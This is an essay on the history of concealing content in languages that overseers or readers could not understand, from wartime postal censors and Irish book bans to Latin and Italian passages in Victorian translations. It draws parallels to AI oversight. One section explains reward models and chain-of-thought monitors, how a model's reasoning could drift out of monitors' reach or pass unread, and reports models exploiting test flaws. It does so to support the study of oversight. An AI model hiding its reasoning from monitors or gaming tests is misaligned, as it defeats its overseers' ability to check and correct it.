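# How content has been hidden in languages overseers could not read, and what this shows about AI oversight

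## What happens when an overseer can read only some of the languages

Governments, churches and prisons have wanted to control what people read, but some texts were in languages their officials did not know, and others were in languages the officials knew but most of the public did not. Developers of AI systems now have a similar problem. They use people and programs that judge text to train and supervise their models, and these judges handle some languages far better than others. In both settings, the language of a text can determine whether it gets through, regardless of its content.

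In 1946 the Irish state banned *The Midnight Court*, Frank O'Connor's English translation of a bawdy comic poem that Brian Merriman had written in Irish in 1780. Government bookshops meanwhile stocked the Irish original, according to the University of Otago Library's *The Midnight Court*, an exhibition note. The poet Eiléan Ní Chuilleanáin, in *Mirror on a classic*, remembers a reprint of O'Connor's version disappearing from the shelves of Cork's public library, although the poetry book she used at school contained the first twenty lines of the Irish. (Those lines describe a summer morning. The class had to stop there.)

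The censors could probably read Irish. Ó Séaghdha (2019), in *How has censorship affected Irish language books?*, points out that good Irish helped people to enter the civil service and rise in it, and suspects that the blind spots lay with the public figures outside the Censorship Board who petitioned it and the minister. According to Merriman's biographer Diarmuid Breathnach, someone had also told the board that O'Connor had mistranslated two lines, so somebody had evidently compared the two versions. The board relied on others to bring it books. Customs officers opened parcels from abroad, and organised groups searched books for objectionable passages, marked them and sent them in (Ó Drisceoil, 2005, *'The best banned in the land'*). The Irish poem was already on sale in the state's own shops, so it would hardly have come in through customs, and apparently none of the groups complained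 about it.

### Overseers and the public they protect

An *overseer* is whoever decides whether a text passes: a censor, a customs officer, a court, or a person or program that judges what an AI system writes. The *protected public* means the readers the overseer wants to keep the text from. These are different people with different languages, so it matters which texts each can read. A text is hidden only from people who cannot read it. *What It Means to Be "Hidden"*, the introduction to the Hidden Literacies collection of little-known American writings, gives the example of texts in the Cherokee syllabary, which are not hidden from people who read Cherokee.

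An overseer has *partial literacy* when it can read some of the languages it receives but not others. New Zealand's wartime postal censors were in this position. The Ashburton Guardian's *Alien Tongues* (1941) reported that they might receive letters in as many as eighty languages, but accepted only five: English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. An overseer may also understand a language only in part. The article raised the concern that interpreters trained in New Zealand rarely knew enough idiom and slang, and might miss an insult that depended on the name of some disreputable foreign institution.

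A *learned language* is one that people know mainly through schooling, such as Latin in modern Europe. Reviewing Françoise Waquet's history of Latin in the London Review of Books in 2001, Anthony Grafton wrote that Latin "could conceal or reveal". It kept certain books from young readers, and it let educated men write about sex in terms they could not use in everyday language. Many boys who studied Latin never learned much of it, so it shut out more people than the number of Latin schools might suggest.

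Two practices depend on some readers understanding what others can't. *Selective untranslation* means translating a work but leaving chosen passages in the original or in a third language, so that an English reader of a Roman poet might come to a page of Latin. *Scholarly veiling* means using a learned language, technical terms or indirect writing so that only trained readers can follow. In *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952), the political philosopher Leo Strauss described how some authors facing persecution wrote indirectly, putting the truth about crucial matters only "between the lines" for intelligent and trustworthy readers. Anyone can see where an untranslated passage begins, but a reader who misses the point of a veiled text may not know that they missed anything.

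### Who can read the text, and whom the rule covers

Three situations look alike from a distance, because in each of them the language of a text affects its fate.

Sometimes the overseer can read the text but the public it is protecting cannot. In 1888 and 1889 English courts twice convicted the publisher Henry Vizetelly of indecency for selling two-shilling translations of Émile Zola's novels. The authorities suppressed the translations but not the French originals, and Harskamp (2016), in *A Matter of Morals*, concludes that they were judging the presumed audience and not the content. A later edition supports this reading. In 1894 and 1895 a private club, the Lutetian Society, issued unexpurgated English versions of six of the more controversial novels to its members, including *La terre*, one of the books that had alarmed the campaigners. Restricting the books to members could limit their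 audience, as publishing in French had. The Irish board similarly banned leading continental novelists only in English translation.

Elsewhere the overseer is the one who cannot read. In 2022 the Michigan prison service was barring dictionaries in Spanish and Swahili, along with any other foreign-language book for which staff could not find a translation. Its spokesperson, Chris Gautz, told the reporters of NHPR's *Michigan prisons ban Spanish and Swahili dictionaries to prevent inmate disruptions* (2022) that prisoners who learned "a very obscure language" could talk freely in front of staff about contraband or assaults. Here the position of Zola's censors is reversed, since the people under control can read more than the people controlling them. (Swahili is not obscure, and Spanish is the second most spoken language in American homes.)

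A text can also pass because the rule doesn't cover its language, even though the overseer can read it. The press law that the British imposed on India in 1878 applied to newspapers in Indian languages but not to those in English. *The Midnight Court* in Irish is a similar case, although the Irish statute covered any book and simply was not enforced against books in Irish. A rule can also bar a language that the overseer can read. New Zealand's post office employed people who read Italian, yet it accepted only English in letters to English-speaking countries.

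Treating these situations as the same leads to bad remedies. More translators would have helped Michigan's prison staff. They would not have changed the treatment of Zola's work in French, which the authorities deliberately left alone, or of an English-language newspaper in India, which officials could restrict only if the law changed.

### The default rule

The *default rule* determines whether a text that nobody has read passes, waits, gets a middling score, or is refused by the overseer.

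One American agency went through the first three of these within about six months. *Return to Sender* (Fiset, 2001) describes how the United States censored the mail of foreign nationals it detained around the Second World War. In 1941 the immigration service sent a single German-speaking officer to its camp at Fort Lincoln, North Dakota. By the end of August the officer was opening the incoming mail of four detainees and the outgoing mail of four others, and everyone else's letters passed unread. After the attack on Pearl Harbor the service wanted to read everything but lacked the readers, so camp administrators at first required all outgoing letters to be in English. This in effect refused letters in other languages, and it cut off many Japanese immigrants who could write only Japanese and could not find a scribe. Incoming letters to the Japanese detainees at Fort Missoula, Montana, were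 held until a censor who read Japanese arrived on January 21, 1942. By then, bundles of them had nearly reached the ceiling of a storage room.

Wartime censors seem to have commonly refused to pass letters they could not read. Myron Fox, a historian of military mail, says in PBS's *Censorship!* that a soldier's letter home in Polish or Italian usually went undelivered because the typical censor did not know what was in it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Yiddish Speaking DPs in Germany Barred by Army Rules from Sending Letters* reported that, more than a year after the liberation of Europe, about 50,000 Jewish refugees still could not write to relatives abroad in Yiddish, the only language they wrote, because it was not on the army censor's approved list. An official familiar with the problem attributed this to bureaucratic inflexibility, not a wish to silence anyone.

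An AI program built to score text returns a number for whatever it receives, so it may give a middling score to text it cannot judge. A human censor can put aside a letter they cannot read.

When an overseer cannot read a text, the default rule matters more than the overseer's skill, because skill affects only the decisions made after reading. Skill in German does not help a censor judge a letter in Japanese. Passing all unread letters lets every dangerous one through, while refusing them all stops every harmless one. By their own figures, the camp censors passed more than 98 percent of the letters they examined with no cuts or only minor ones. If the letters that nobody could read were similar, a blanket refusal stopped about fifty acceptable letters for each one that a reader would have cut heavily or sent back. The unread letters may have been different, though, because people may write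 more frankly when they don't expect a censor to read their mail.

How an overseer treats text it can't read also affects which language people choose. Iwao Matsushita, a detainee from Seattle whom Fiset quotes, wrote, "As the Japanese censor is away again I write this in English." Refusing or delaying unread text pushes ordinary writers towards languages the overseer can read. Letting it pass gives anyone with something to hide a reason to use a language the overseer can't read, as Gautz feared in Michigan.

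An overseer can avoid the default by relying on someone else who reads the language. The American camps filled most of their Japanese-language posts with Korean residents, whose occupiers had forced them to learn Japanese. But the overseer cannot easily check such a reader's work. New Zealand's officials wanted interpreters with impeccable histories because a disloyal one could approve subversive letters without anyone noticing.

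Refusing material it cannot read also weakens an overseer's incentive to find someone who can. Michigan could surely have found someone who read Spanish. Gautz said that the department would be open to reviewing foreign-language books if requests became more common, but prisoners have little reason to keep requesting books they expect staff to reject. The department lifted its ban on foreign-language dictionaries in July 2022. That September, WKAR's *ACLU wants the state Department of Corrections to allow inmates access to* (2022) reported that other foreign-language books still needed an approved English translation, and that the ACLU was asking the department to judge them case by case instead.

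### How overseers judge the text of AI models

A large language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text until it can continue whatever text it receives. That alone does not make it helpful or well behaved, so they train it further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called *raters* compare or score the model's answers to the same request. Because raters are slow and expensive, developers use their judgments to train another program, the *reward model*, to predict what raters would prefer and score answers in their place. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Raters and reward models are both overseers, and when few raters know a language, the reward model has had few judgments in that language to learn from.

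*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards a model only for its final answer. For example, a model earns the reward if its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or if its program passes automatic tests, regardless of how its reasoning reads. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks, models of the usual design have to use this text as working memory, because a long series of steps does not fit into the computation behind a single word.

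A *monitor* is a person or, more often, another model that reads outputs or chains of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. For example, models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. When a monitor flags something, developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought fragile. In RLHF, nearly all the training signal comes from text that people wrote or evaluated, which keeps the model's language close to theirs. Outcome-based training lacks this constraint, so the model's reasoning may drift until people can't follow it. Even a readable chain of thought can leave out important reasoning. A monitor that only raises flags will also let through text it cannot understand, unless its designers set it to flag such text.

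### The cases that left no record

The known cases of concealment are those that somebody announced, discovered or prosecuted, so the historical record omits any hidden text that no overseer noticed and nobody revealed. Hidden Literacies quotes the political scientist James C. Scott, who remarked that the historical goal of peasants had been "to stay out of the archives", and that when they did appear there, something had usually gone badly wrong.

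Melzer's *A Chronological Compilation of Testimonial Evidence for Esotericism* gathers many explicit statements about philosophers' hidden writing, from Homer to Wittgenstein. These statements are good evidence that people believed philosophers wrote this way, but they do not establish that any particular passage has a concealed meaning.

The surviving record overrepresents messages that censors caught. Researchers found more than 500 soldiers' letters in the US National Archives, which survive there because censors confiscated them. Letters that got through went to families, who may have thrown them away. Some German internees wrote in milk, citrus juice or urine on the insides of envelopes, and the censorship office set up a laboratory in Washington to detect these messages. The laboratory could test only a sample of the mail. Its finds show how people hid messages, but nobody knows how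 many it missed, so nobody can calculate how often the method worked.

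## Sexual passages left in Latin or Italian in English books

Some hidden text is thoroughly documented because publishers printed it and shops sold it. From the late eighteenth century until well into the twentieth, respectable English books would switch to Latin, Greek, French or Italian for sexual passages. Publishers did this openly, and some explained it in their prefaces.

### Gibbon and the "decent obscurity" of Latin

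Edward Gibbon published *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* in six volumes between 1776 and 1788. Critics attacked the last three as indecent, and Gibbon wrote in his memoirs (available on Project Gutenberg) that he never could understand why. He argued that the earlier volumes had been just as frank without anyone objecting, that a historian had to describe the manners of the age, and that the vices of the empress Theodora were an essential part of Justinian's reign. He added that his English was chaste and that he had left the licentious passages "in the obscurity of a learned language".

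In his fortieth chapter, for example, Gibbon reports that the historian Procopius had described Theodora's performances in the theatre, then announces that her pleasures and her arts "must be veiled in the obscurity of a learned language". He puts the details in footnotes, in Procopius's Greek. Some of the sexual content remains in the notes' English, so a reader with no Greek still learns that ten young men feasted with Theodora at one supper and that "her charity was universal". Gibbon also mentions that he had heard of a learned prelate, by then dead, who was fond of quoting one of the Greek passages in conversation, though a bishop might have been expected to object to it.

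Writers often credit Gibbon with the phrase "the decent obscurity of a learned language", but neither passage contains the word "decent". The full phrase appears in "The Loves of the Triangles", a parody of Erasmus Darwin's poem about the love lives of plants, which the *Anti-Jacobin*, a conservative weekly, printed on 16 April 1798. In Project Gutenberg's text of the paper's verse, a mock-learned footnote on the "osculation" (kissing) of curves refers readers to the mathematician Huygens, who had "veiled this delicate and inflammatory subject in the decent obscurity of a learned language". The parodists probably had the *Decline and Fall* in mind rather than the memoirs, which had come out two years earlier, because the history uses "veiled" and the memoirs use "left". Somebody may have added "decent" before them. Six weeks before the parody, the same paper had promised not to shock its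 "fair readers" with some original Greek, so the convention was evidently familiar enough to joke about.

Gibbon wrote his two chapters on the rise of Christianity in plain English, without this protection. He later admitted that he might have softened them if he had foreseen how many enemies they would make. Stuart-Buttle's *Subject only to the Empire of time* reports that Thomas Bowdler's expurgated edition of 1826 dropped both chapters, along with the sharper footnotes, as unfit for young people and women.

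### The tale of Alibech

Giovanni Boccaccio's *Decameron*, written in Italian in the fourteenth century, has a hundred tales told over ten days. In the tenth tale of the third day, a girl called Alibech goes into the desert to learn how to serve God. A hermit named Rustico teaches her that the best way is to put the devil back in hell, his euphemism for sex.

English translators struggled with the sexual passages in the *Decameron* for almost three centuries. G. H. McWilliam described this history in the introduction to his Penguin translation, and Literature Stack Exchange's *why is this chunk of the decameron day 3 story 10 left* summarises his account. The library record of the 1741 version, *The decameron, or ten days entertainment of Boccace*, identifies its anonymous translator as Charles Balguy.

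| Edition | Treatment of the tale |
|---|---|
| 1620 and 1704, anonymous | Omit it entirely, with one other tale |
| 1741, Balguy | Restores it, with pieces missing |
| 1804, revision of Balguy | Cuts it further |
| 1855, W. K. Kelly | Includes it in a "complete" text with some passages in French or Italian |
| 1886, John Payne | Translates everything, for private subscribers |
| Undated American reprint of Payne | Has a passage in Italian |
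| 1903, J. M. Rigg | Leaves more than half in Italian |

Leaving the passage in Italian was at first a step towards openness, because earlier editors had cut it. It also let an editor sell the book as the whole work. Kelly called his edition "COMPLETE, although a few passages are in French or Italian". One of the early anonymous translators had instead promised a text so carefully managed that "the fair Sex may read it without blushing".

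Payne's version was privately printed for the Villon Society, and McWilliam counts it as unexpurgated. The American reprint, *The Decameron of Giovanni Boccaccio*, has Payne's name on the title page but leaves a passage of this tale in Italian. The reprint's publisher most likely put the Italian back for the general market. The typesetter left off all the accents, which suggests that nobody in the shop read Italian.

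The catalogue entry for *The Decameron of Giovanni Boccaccio* (1903) records that Rigg's title page describes the book as "faithfully translated". Yet Brown University's online copy of Rigg has no English for paragraphs 13 to 31 of the tale's 35. Rigg himself left the gap. Instead of giving a reason, he cited tradition, writing in a footnote that no apology was needed for leaving the details untranslated, "in accordance with precedent".

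### Martial in Italian

The Roman poet Martial wrote more than 1,550 epigrams in the first century, many of them obscene. In 1860 the publisher Henry Bohn brought out an English Martial in his Classical Library, a series priced for the middle class. Arcara (2019), in *I classici ‘proibiti’ nell’età vittoriana tra pornografia e poesia saffica*, describes how Bohn printed some of the most obscene poems in Latin, followed by Giuspanio Graglia's eighteenth-century Italian translation instead of an English one. Graglia had used anatomical words such as *membro* and *masturbatore*, and Bohn commended this as a way of "refining impurities".

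Bohn's edition of Martial put the sexual passages in Italian because the Latin was already on the page, so repeating it would have translated nothing, and leaving a blank would have broken the promise of a complete Martial. Borrowing Graglia's Italian also meant that nobody working for Bohn had to write an obscene sentence in any language.

The Loeb Classical Library also used Italian to hide sexual passages. James Loeb, an American philanthropist, founded the series in 1910 to bring Greek and Latin authors to the public, with the original text and an English translation on facing pages. According to Harvard Magazine's *Some Classical Profanity*, books with "naughty" passages then risked being banned or burned, so Loeb told translators to alter the licentious parts. In *Why I ... am delighted that the 'dirty' bits are to be restored* (2000), the classicist Mary Beard recalls that translators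 put the "dirty" sections into Italian or skipped them. Walter Ker, who translated Martial for the series in 1919, explained that he had used dashes and paraphrase to put as many epigrams as possible into English. He used Italian for those he considered wholly impossible.

### One epigram from 1860 to 1993

In the forty-sixth epigram of Martial's first book, the speaker complains to Hedylus that being told to hurry kills his desire, and says he would climax sooner if he were asked to wait. The four-line poem was difficult for a Victorian editor because Hedylus is male, even though it contains no coarse words.

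Bohn printed the poem in three versions on the same page: Martial's Latin, "Ad Hedylum"; Graglia's Italian, "A Edilo"; and a rhymed English version by a poet named Fletcher, which turns Hedylus into a woman, Hedyla. Readers who knew only English got a poem about a man and a woman, while those who knew Latin or Italian could read what Martial had written. Anyone with a few weeks of Latin could compare the endings of the names and see that the English had been changed.

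Arcara thinks that Bohn almost displayed the alteration, as a hint to moderately educated men. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Fletcher had published his translation in the 1650s, so the change of sex was two hundred years old when Bohn reprinted it. Bohn's volume also includes older English verse for many other epigrams, including harmless ones. An editor collecting whatever translations existed would have produced the same page without intending any hint.

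Eight years later some anonymous translators answered Bohn with *The Index Expurgatorius of Martial*. They printed 150 leather-bound copies for private circulation, and John Camden Hotten, a London bookseller known for obscene books, sold them. Arcara counts the poet Swinburne among the translators. In the preface they ridiculed the English "monomania for refining impurities", using Bohn's own phrase against him, and said they had chosen exactly the epigrams he had left out. Yet the first poem in the book is the one to Hedylus, which Bohn had printed in full in two languages. Evidently they considered it left out because neither language was English. They supplied the English in both prose and verse, kept Hedylus male, and added many notes comparing Roman sexual habits with those of contemporary England.

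The general reader had to wait until 1993, when D. R. Shackleton Bailey's edition replaced Ker's in the Loeb series. A 2009 article on Martial in The New York Review of Books describes the new edition as having "unblushing versions of all the lascivious poems". It quotes the one about a dancing girl from Cádiz who "would make a masturbator out of Hippolytus himself". Hippolytus was a byword for chastity. Bohn's edition had printed the word for "masturbator" in 1860, in Graglia's Italian.

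Roger Pearse later put most of Bohn's translation online, and explains in the preface (Pearse (2008), in *Martial, Epigrams*) that he has usually left out both the Latin and the Italian of the obscene poems. He reviewed most of them using Ker's Loeb edition, and restored one or two that he thought Bohn had dropped to suit Victorian schoolrooms. Pearse refers readers who want the omitted poems to the modern Loeb, whereas readers of Bohn's printed edition could take the Italian to someone who knew the language.

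### Krafft-Ebing's Latin

The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing used the same method in medicine and stated its purpose more exactly than any of the classicists. His *Psychopathia Sexualis*, first published in German in 1886, collects case histories of what he regarded as sexual disorders, for doctors and lawyers. He wrote in the preface that, to keep unqualified people from reading it, he had chosen a title only the learned would understand, used technical terms wherever he could, and put certain passages he found particularly revolting into Latin.

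Krafft-Ebing's *Psychopathia Sexualis* veils sexual content both with scholarly language and by switching into Latin. A typical case history describes the patient's childhood, family and marriage in ordinary prose, switches to Latin for the sexual act, and then switches back. The surrounding story often makes it fairly clear what kind of thing the Latin contains, though not the details. Charles Gilbert Chaddock's 1892 English translation left the Latin as it was. An American edition with the Latin put into English came out in 1965.

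Some in Krafft-Ebing's own profession thought the precautions did not go far enough. In 1893 the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewer doubted whether anyone should have translated the book at all, and seriously suggested what the *Anti-Jacobin* had written as a joke, that it would have been better entirely in Latin, "veiled in the decent obscurity of a dead language".

Classical scholars could be just as indirect. Harrison and Stray's *Expurgating the Classics* (2012) includes a chapter by Daniel Orrells on Walter Headlam's commentary on the Greek poet Herodas. In one of Herodas's sketches, two women discuss a missing dildo. Headlam gives the usual Greek word for the object without translating it and refers the reader to other scholarly works, so readers needed a good library as well as good Greek to follow him.

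### Who could read what

For most of the nineteenth century, Latin and Greek were the core of an education at Oxford and Cambridge, where much of the British ruling class studied. Judges, bishops, headmasters and many publishers could therefore read the passages in these books that were hidden from other readers. Most working people had never had a Latin lesson, and women could not study classics at university until the first women's colleges opened around 1870. Arcara quotes a song from Gilbert and Sullivan's *Princess Ida* (1884) in which a lady professor recommends Ovid, Aristophanes and Juvenal to a girl student but advises her to "get them Bowdlerized". The historian Richard Jenkyns, whom Arcara cites, suggests that men had a reason to keep the classics to themselves, since these texts introduced young gentlemen to the topics of the smoking room.

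The arrangement fits an overseer who can read everything and a protected public that can't. It fits less well in two places.

Leaving sexual passages in Latin was supposed to protect boys, whom adults regarded as especially easy to corrupt, but boys at the better schools spent years learning the language. A clever boy of fourteen could therefore read passages that a farm labourer of fifty could not.

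The other is Italian. Girls from prosperous families often learned French and some Italian, as accomplishments, while their brothers learned Latin. A man who knew Latin didn't need Graglia's Italian in Bohn's Martial. It helped readers who knew Italian but no Latin, and many of them must have been women. Philip Lawton, who studied the Loeb series for *Expurgating the Classics*, concludes that its evasions closed parts of the translations to nearly everyone except classically educated men. That seems right for the untranslated and paraphrased passages, but it is probably a little too simple for the Italian ones. Perhaps editors assumed that a woman who could read Italian was beyond protection. The contributor on Literature Stack Exchange makes a similar joke about the translator who resorted to French.

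The overseers seem to have consented to this, though the evidence is indirect because no English statute made an exception for Latin. The authorities could read these books, many of them had read the unexpurgated authors at school, and they left the learned editions alone. Loeb's instructions to translators show that he worked to the limits he expected officials to enforce. Heterodox philosophy in Latin was different, because rulers could also read it but often wanted to suppress it. In a small American example, Potter Stewart, the Supreme Court justice who said of hard-core pornography, "I know it when I see it", owned a copy of the Oxford Latin text of Martial. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books now owns that copy and wonders what Stewart made of the poems.

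### The Hicklin test

Under English law, whether a book was obscene also depended on the reader. The Obscene Publications Act of 1857 allowed magistrates to order obscene stock seized and destroyed, but did not define obscenity. The definition came from *Regina v. Hicklin* in 1868, a case about a pamphlet in two languages.

Henry Scott, a metal broker in Wolverhampton, belonged to a society that campaigned against Roman Catholicism. He sold, at cost price, copies of *The Confessional Unmasked*, which quoted Catholic theologians on the questions a priest might ask in confession, many of them about sex. The theologians' Latin was printed on one side of the page and an English translation on the other. Scott wanted Protestants to see what priests had been reading. The magistrates ordered his stock destroyed, he appealed, and the case reached the Court of Queen's Bench.

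Scott's lawyer argued that his purpose was honest. The court was willing to believe this but held that it made no difference. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether the matter tended to "deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to such influences, and "into whose hands a publication of this sort may fall". He said the pamphlet was reportedly sold at street corners, where it would reach people of every class and age.

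Under this test, the same text may be lawful in a seminary and obscene on a street corner, because different people read it in each place. The judges reasoned similarly about pictures and medical books. When Scott's lawyer mentioned a painting of Venus in the Dulwich gallery, Mr Justice Lush replied that a picture might hang in a public gallery, but it did not follow that people could sell photographs of it in the street. The court also accepted that a medical book might contain material that would be criminal in a shop window.

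Latin helped a publisher under Cockburn's test by limiting who could read a passage, since a person who can't read it is unlikely to be depraved by it. But Latin did not guarantee safety. A school edition of Martial was certain to reach young people who knew enough Latin to understand some of it. Taken literally, the test should have worried schoolbook publishers more than it worried Bohn. In *Expurgating the Classics*, T. J. Leary concludes that the editors of an 1884 school Martial could not have published it without some censorship.

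Publishers also controlled who got a book by keeping it expensive and scarce. The *Index Expurgatorius* was printed in 150 copies in the same year as the Hicklin judgment, and in 1896 Leonard Smithers issued 100 copies of an unexpurgated, illustrated *Lysistrata*. Publishers seem to have trusted scarcity less than Latin, though. Arcara notes that they often put false details on their title pages to avoid prosecution. Several of Smithers's translations carry the name of an invented firm, the Erotika Biblion Society, while Bohn used his own name.

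### The Vizetelly trials

Henry Vizetelly removed the language barrier by publishing Zola's novels in cheap English editions, and he was prosecuted twice for it. His first trial, in October 1888, covered three of the novels, including *The Soil*, a version of *La terre*. The solicitor general began reading passages aloud, the jurors asked whether they had to hear them all, and Vizetelly changed his plea to guilty. The court fined him £100 and bound him over to be of good behaviour for a year. He made some cuts and went on selling Zola's novels. In May 1889 he pleaded guilty again, and the court sent him to prison for three months. He was in his late sixties, and his firm did not survive.

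Harskamp found in his study of the case that the French editions escaped, though this does not establish how freely shops sold them. The customs law of 1876 banned the import of indecent books in any language, so an importer of *La terre* depended on the restraint of officials, and the record shows that officials exercised it.

Vizetelly's translations of Zola reached a different audience from the French originals mostly because far more clerks read English than French. His critics made much of the price, and two shillings was cheap for a novel. But the originals cost three and a half francs in Paris, a little under three shillings at the exchange rate of the time, so a clerk who could afford the translation could nearly afford the original. The language did not have to be a learned one, either. Plenty of middle-class women read French, and the authorities seem to have found that risk acceptable.

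Some of the foreign passages disappeared when obscenity law eased, but others stayed for decades, which suggests that the law was not the only reason for them. Penguin published Paul Turner's translation of the Greek romance *Daphnis and Chloe* in 1956 and an unexpurgated revision in 1968, after a jury acquitted the firm of obscenity in 1960 over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Loeb Martial kept Ker's Italian for thirty-three years after that verdict, probably because replacing it meant retranslating the whole poet, and few people were eager to pay for a new translation.

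### What a change of language gives away

In the first canto of Byron's *Don Juan* (1819), the young hero's tutors give him an expurgated Martial as part of his classical education. The editors did not want to mutilate the poet altogether, so they collected all the grosser parts in an appendix, which Byron remarks saves "the trouble of an index".

Such books existed among the Delphin Classics, Latin editions made for the heir to the French throne. James Morwood, in another chapter of *Expurgating the Classics*, takes these editions to be the likely source of the joke. In the Delphin Catullus of 1685, the editor, Philippe Dubois, moved indecent material, from single words to six lines at a time, to the back of the book and added a generous commentary. Unless somebody had cut those pages out, a boy could find all the obscene parts of Catullus in one place, with the hard words explained. Similarly,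 one continental edition of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall* moved every note, including the one on Theodora's supper, into the last two of its fourteen volumes.

Putting a passage into Italian marks it in the same way. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that the old Loeb's Italian made the obscenities no less conspicuous than Byron's appendix had. A reader can find them by turning the right-hand pages until the English stops. Even a customs officer who read only English could have listed every such poem in an afternoon. Developers who penalise an AI model for switching languages in its reasoning rely on the same fact, since detecting a switch is much easier than understanding what follows it.

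Other methods of expurgation do not have this weakness. The Loeb Catullus of 1913 printed the sixteenth poem as a "fragment", so that a reader would blame a damaged manuscript. Translators of another of his poems turned the boy Juventius into a girl, like Bohn's Hedyla but without the Latin and Italian alongside to reveal the change. The 1924 Loeb *Lysistrata* has its heroine propose that the women sit at home "powdered and trimmed", which reads smoothly. Jeffrey Henderson's later version of the speech, which Harvard Magazine prints beside the old one, has the husbands visibly aroused. Bohn did not always resort to Italian either. Pearse flagged places where the translation silently omits obscene material and warned that there must be more. A reader can easily count the Italian poems in Bohn, but would have to check all of Martial line by line to count the silent cuts.

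An editor who left a passage in a foreign language preserved it for people who could read it, but also showed everyone else where it was. The editor could instead hide the passage's existence by cutting or softening it, but then every reader, including scholars, lost the original.

A switch of language also reveals less when the book often switches for ordinary reasons. In Bohn's Martial, Italian appears only where the poem is obscene, so it identifies the obscene poems almost perfectly. Gibbon's footnotes contain so much Latin and Greek about taxes, sieges and heresies that the language alone would not have shown readers which passages were sexual, but Gibbon said in English which ones he was veiling.

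### Who actually read the passages

Schoolboys very likely found the sexual passages in these books at once, as almost everyone who writes about the books assumes, but the evidence is mostly anecdote. Byron's account comes from a comic poem, though Morwood reasonably guesses that he may have used the Delphin editions as a pupil at Harrow. The New York Review of Books describes "prurient youths" of the early twentieth century turning to the Loeb Martial, but names none. A boy could easily find a page of Italian without being able to read it, and none of this evidence shows how many boys looked or how much they understood.

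The documented readers are fewer, and mostly adults. The translators of the *Index Expurgatorius* had plainly read Bohn's Martial carefully, since they quoted the preface against him. They were educated men who could read the Latin, so the Italian hid nothing from them.

The best evidence of readers whom an author had tried to exclude is the many letters Krafft-Ebing received from people outside medicine and law who had recognised themselves in *Psychopathia Sexualis*. The historian Harry Oosterhuis describes these letters in *Stepchildren of Nature* (2000). The correspondents sent Krafft-Ebing their life stories, and he printed some of them as new cases in later editions. The learned title and technical terms had not kept laymen away. The letters are weaker evidence of whether the Latin did, because many of the writers were well-educated men who would have studied it at school.

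There is no comparable record here for women, servants and factory workers, and its absence is hard to interpret. It could mean that the Latin or Italian kept them from understanding the passages, or equally that people who had worked out a page of Martial with a borrowed dictionary saw no reason to write it down.

In 2022, someone reading Rigg's *Decameron* on the Brown University site found that the English stopped in the tale of Alibech. The reader, who didn't know the language of the untranslated passage, asked Literature Stack Exchange why it was there, and guessed that it was censorship because the passage was probably the most sexually explicit in the book so far.

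## Spinoza in Latin and Koerbagh in Dutch

Latin protected heterodox religious writing less than it protected obscene poetry. In 1668 Adriaan Koerbagh, an Amsterdam doctor and lawyer, published an attack on Christian doctrine in Dutch, and he died in prison the following year. Within a few months of Koerbagh's death, the philosopher Benedict de Spinoza, who had known him, published the *Theological-Political Treatise* anonymously and in Latin. The authorities eventually banned Spinoza's book, but they never tried him.

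Spinoza and Koerbagh both identified God with the whole of nature, ruled out miracles and denied that Moses had written the first five books of the Bible. Both books came out in Amsterdam, although Spinoza no longer lived there. Their cases differed in several ways besides language, so the choice of Latin or Dutch may not fully explain why Koerbagh was ruined and Spinoza was not.

### Koerbagh's dictionaries

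Koerbagh thought that learned words kept ordinary people ignorant, and he compared people who used such words without understanding them to talking birds. His first book, published in 1664, was a dictionary that translated lawyers' Latin into Dutch. Hamans (2020), in *Death of a purist*, writes that Koerbagh wanted to show that people could study and practise law in Dutch, and to help those without Latin understand their lawyers.

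In February 1668 Koerbagh published a larger dictionary, *Een Bloemhof van allerley lieflijkheyd* ("A Flower Garden of All Kinds of Loveliness"). It had 672 small pages and explained thousands of foreign words used in Dutch. Many entries were harmless, such as his remark that caviar tasted like soap. But under "Bible" he wrote that the word was Greek for "book" and could equally describe the tales of Reynard the Fox. He called the Trinity an invention with no basis in Scripture, and wrote that nobody knew who Jesus's father was.

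Koerbagh also accused the Bible's translators of leaving some Greek words untranslated. The Greek words behind "angel" and "devil" mean "messenger" and "slanderer", and Dutch had ordinary words for both. He argued that keeping the Greek had allowed theologians to invent a class of spirits and frighten people with them. He thought the clergy objected to plain Dutch because they were afraid that the "common man" might become wise.

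### The trial

The Amsterdam church council acted within about a week, resolving on 23 February to complain to the burgomasters, the city's four mayors. Israel (2021), in *Adriaan Koerbagh, a Tragic Hero*, describes how its delegates had passages read aloud to them at the city hall. The sheriff seized the copies he could find, and Koerbagh fled to Culemborg, a small town outside the province's jurisdiction.

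There he finished a second book, *A Light Shining in Dark Places*, which argued his case at length. His brother Johannes, a theologian, found a printer in Utrecht. The printer read the sheets as they came off the press, stopped at about the eleventh, and handed the manuscript to the authorities. A book in Dutch had to get past everyone who worked on it. A printer might have caught a Latin book too, since many knew some Latin, but fewer people in the shop could have followed it. An informer then gave Koerbagh away for a reward, and officers arrested him in Leiden on 18 July.

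The legal basis was a 1653 decree by the province of Holland against books denying the Trinity. Israel explains that it was illegal to deny the Trinity or the divinity of Christ, but not to define God as everything that exists. Koerbagh had denied both in print, and he confessed to writing the two books.

The magistrates mostly wanted to know who had helped him. They asked about Johannes and Spinoza, and Adriaan admitted knowing Spinoza but denied that they had ever discussed his work. The only recorded question about language concerned Hebrew. *A Light* relied on the Hebrew text of the Old Testament, and the magistrates pointed out that Adriaan knew no Hebrew but Johannes did, which they used as evidence of an accomplice.

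Neither Israel nor Leeuwenburgh's biography of Koerbagh, *More Radical than Spinoza* (2024), mentions anyone asking him why he had written in Dutch. Perhaps nobody needed to ask, because he had defended the choice in the preface to the *Bloemhof*.

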